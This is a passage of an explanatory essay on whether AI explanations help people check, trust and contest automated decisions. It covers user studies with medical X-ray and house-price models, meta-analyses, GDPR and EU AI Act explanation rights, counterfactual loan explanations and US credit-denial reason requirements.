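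Judging by his examples, neither looks like a hard limit for the models of 2026. AlphaZero had already mastered chess without anyone interpreting it, even though the result of a game depends on dozens of moves. Today's language models train on both formal and informal text, and the same chatbot can summarise an encyclopedia article and explain a joke from social media.

Both problems are still good reasons to want interpretability. Chatbots can read social media partly because they were trained on similar text. Broader training makes more settings familiar to a model, but users still can't tell which ones it hasn't learned to handle. When an AI system takes a harmful action after a long series of steps, its developers need to find out which step went wrong and why.

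### People are opaque too

People can also be wrong about their own reasons, like Søgaard's doctor, who did not know that a patient's bushy eyebrows had influenced her diagnosis. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues also think people wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

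Zerilli and colleagues still think algorithms should explain their decisions, but by giving reasons rather than describing their internal machinery. A judge justifies a sentence this way, by citing the offence and the law without describing her brain. This is a sensible standard for justifying a decision, but an X-ray network could give good medical reasons for a diagnosis that it had actually based on a marker in the image.

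In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the hidden processes behind people's decisions are fairly stable and alike. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce mistakes or forms of discrimination that nobody has seen before. A tired radiologist may miss a faint shadow on a lung, but she would not diagnose COVID-19 from the style of a marker, as the X-ray networks did.

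Hill's argument justifies a higher standard for today's AI but not necessarily for all AI. He accepts that the relevant difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had made it as predictable. On his account, we can tolerate human opacity because we have long experience of how people behave, which puts him closer to the reliabilists than his conclusion suggests.

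### One patient

A model's accuracy record covers many decisions, but a patient wants to know about her own. Lipton points out that trust can depend on which cases a model gets right as well as on how many. If a model makes mistakes only where people would make them too, handing over the decision isn't expected to make results worse. If it makes mistakes on cases that people find easy, keeping a person in charge may help, even if the model is better on average.

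Suppose a model correctly reads 891 of 900 X-rays taken on fixed machines and 79 of 100 taken on portable ones. Its accuracy is 97% overall, but 99% for fixed machines and 79% for portable ones. A patient X-rayed on a portable machine should therefore expect 79%. But she may also be over 80 and have a pacemaker, and perhaps only two patients in the test shared all three characteristics. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the overall record does not show which characteristics matter. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

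An explanation of this one decision could help. If the doctor learned that the model had responded to a marker, she would know to disregard its answer, even if the model was accurate on average. If it had responded to a shadow on the left lung, she could look at the shadow herself.

A model's average accuracy may be enough for someone who makes thousands of similar decisions and can absorb the mistakes. The insurer in Bornstein's essay was in roughly that position, though it still chose the model it could follow. A patient can't offset a missed cancer against other people's correct diagnoses. Blackman reviews the arguments about medical AI and finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who makes the final decision can compare the model's answer with her own reading of the X-ray. But if the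 two disagree and the model gives no reasons, she has only its average record and her own to decide which to believe.

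## Do explanations help people check and contest decisions?

An explanation helps a doctor who disagrees with a model only if she can use it to tell the model's mistakes from its correct answers. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by showing them the same predictions with different accompanying information.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the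 researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model, and everyone else guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed most accurately, so by Lipton's test of simulatability they understood their model better than the others did. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although copying the model would on average have given both groups more accurate prices.

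The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million and the prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one responsible for this mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

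The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The participants were members of the public working online, and an estate agent might not have needed the note. The experiments show that someone can predict a model's output well and still miss its largest error, but they don't show that readable models are harmful.

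### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people were with its help, so removing the people would have improved accuracy. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone did so 87% of the time.

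Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from an American law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer.

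On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%, which is not a significant difference. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects could nearly cancel out. For example, if highlights raised accuracy by 1 point when the AI was right and lowered it by 5 when it was wrong, the net effect with an AI that is right 84% of the time would be 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points.

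Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote short supporting arguments for both right and wrong answers. That part of the study therefore tested how people respond to plausible arguments unconnected to how the AI reached its answers.

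Language models can now write explanations on demand. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing its explanation, they were more confident but were right 48.8% of the time.

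### A biased model in the hospital

Professionals might be harder to mislead than members of the public. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

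Each clinician first diagnosed two patients alone, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six more with an AI's help. The AI was a standard model for three patients and a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. Half the clinicians also saw the model's heat maps of the X-rays. The table shows the change in accuracy from working alone, in percentage points.

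| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so Jabbour and colleagues can't rule out a modest benefit. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have restored less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

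Some of the heat maps contained the evidence a clinician needed. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age but irrelevant to pneumonia. To use that evidence, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was responding to age. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed a similar suspicion about X-ray markers by altering the images and rerunning the networks, which a clinician with one patient and a fixed heat map can't do.

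### When explanations help

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but most of that benefit came from the predictions. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had the predictions alone, which is 0.9 of a percentage point if scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. When Haag excluded the studies with a high risk of bias, this difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

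Some explanations could still help even if the average effect is near zero. Among 13 medical studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped in an experiment with 4,302 members of the public, who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The reports were written in specialists' language, so the explanations may have helped participants understand both the reports and the AI.

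Other positive results are less informative. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it would have improved their accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures how often people follow correct advice and override incorrect advice. Explanations raised this measure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but showed no sign of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who agrees with it 5 points more often, whether it is right or wrong, gains 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points on this measure without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

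Explanations are most promising when people also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval for this estimate includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

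Feedback might help, because people who learn the right answer can find out which explanations accompany mistakes, but it may not be enough. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every review, and they still did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Hospitals may also learn the right diagnosis late or never, and a person refused a loan usually has only one decision to learn from.

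### A right to explanation

That person needs an explanation to find out whether the bank treated her properly and what she can do about it, rather than to improve the bank's average accuracy. In 2016 Bornstein wrote in Nautilus that the European Union had proposed a "right to explanation" without specifying what transparency meant, and that it was unclear whether legislators had overlooked the problem or appreciated how complex it was.

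The law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU had already adopted that April and which took effect in May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but isn't legally binding.

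Lawyers disagreed about how much explanation the General Data Protection Regulation requires. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding text required only general information about how a system works, which would let a bank tell every applicant the same thing. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. On their reading, the bank has to tell an applicant something that bears on her own case.

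The EU's Court of Justice came much closer to the second reading on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

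The judges thus rejected simply handing over the numbers, which is the easiest kind of transparency to provide for a neural network. They suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that cites trade secrets must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

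The GDPR right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. In 2023 the same court narrowed the gap by holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person has the last word. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The experiments on users support this extension, since a person who has the last word may simply accept the system's output.

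Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

This leaves it open to argument whether Article 86 applies yet. A claimant could argue that the Omnibus did not affect her right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, separate from the duties of those who build and use high-risk systems. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, so a company could reply that nobody can claim it until the rules classifying those systems apply. In the meantime, a refused borrower can still use the GDPR.

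### A refused loan

The court's suggestion about different data resembles a proposal that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had made in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. To find one, a program looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance between x and x′

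Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's score and the target is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the weight of the first. Wachter and colleagues measure each change relative to how much that quantity typically varies between people.

Suppose an applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and scores 0.41, while the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. Incomes typically vary by €10,000 and debts by €5,000, and λ is 1,000. The bank runs the model on her application and on three altered copies.

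| Income | Debts | Score | Penalty for missing target | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €12,000 | 0.41 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| €33,000 | €12,000 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| €36,000 | €12,000 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| €30,000 | €6,000 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The third row has the lowest total, so the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €36,000. Finding this didn't require looking at the network's weights or activations. A real search would try many more altered applications, but anyone who can submit them and read the scores can do it. The bank's statement is certainly true of the model, because it comes from running the model and involves no claim about its inner workings.

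The explanation is most useful if the bank has made a factual mistake. If she really earns €38,000, she can send her payslips and ask for a new decision. The explanation also gives her something to aim for.

But the explanation omits that halving her debts would also have worked, which she might find easier than getting a 20% pay rise. The model may also count years in the same job, in which case moving to a better-paid one could lower her score. The bank might have changed its model by the time she applies again. The explanation also doesn't show why an income of €36,000 should be enough or whether the model predicts accurately who will repay.

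Suppose the same application from a different postcode would have scored 0.55. The bank's statement about income is still true, but because its search left out postcodes, the applicant never learns that a different address would have been enough to get her the loan. If postcodes in her city closely follow ethnicity, this may be the fact she most needs to contest the decision. A regulator could find it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. This again doesn't require inspecting the network's internals, but someone has to think of testing postcodes.

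Haag's analysis found no benefit from counterfactual explanations, with an estimated effect of −0.02 standard deviations. The people studied were deciding cases with an AI's help, so the result doesn't show whether counterfactuals help people challenge decisions about themselves.

### Reasons for refusing credit in America

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

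The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way for lenders that use a points system to find the reasons for a denial. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an applicant scores 580, with 150 points for income, 120 for debts, 90 for time in her job and 220 for repayment history. If people who just passed average 155, 160, 95 and 190, her debts are the principal reason, because she is 40 points behind on debts and only 5 behind on income and on time in her job.

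A neural network doesn't assign separate points for debts, because their effect can depend on everything else in the application. The lender can estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these estimates can be wrong even about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant. The commentary partly avoids this problem by letting a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. But the factor must be an actual reason for the decision, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

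The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI in a 2022 circular, where it wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real one. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue new ones only where they were necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The duty doesn't depend on guidance, because it is set out in the Act and Regulation B. The circulars are now useful mainly as a record of how the bureau once read the law.

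### Which duties need a readable mechanism?

Senators who wrote a roadmap for American AI policy suggested that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the passage and replies that rules that require perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well. Lenders' duties to borrowers are less demanding than either side suggests, because none of them requires a lender to explain what every part of a network does.

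A bank can describe an AI system's role in a decision, as Article 86 requires, by documenting its own procedure. It can also run altered applications through the system, which often shows which data mattered and what would have changed the result. The Court of Justice has indicated that providing this information may satisfy the GDPR. Checking for discrimination depends mainly on comparing outcomes. A bank can therefore in principle meet all of these duties while using an opaque network.

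The American duty to give the actual principal reasons is harder to meet. If several factors interact, two reasonable methods may rank them differently, and the lender has to defend its choice of method. The law doesn't forbid neural networks, but a lender with an additive model can read each factor's contribution from the model's curves. Additive models are often about as accurate as neural networks on tables of financial data, so the duty is a good practical reason to use them.

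Human oversight is the duty that most requires an understanding of the model. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the duties that the Omnibus postponed, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They need to know enough to recognise when an answer is wrong, but they don't need to follow every calculation. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps would make a system look easier to oversee, but they did not clearly help clinicians oversee it. To show that its explanations work, a company would have to test them with the people who will use them, on cases where the system is mistaken.
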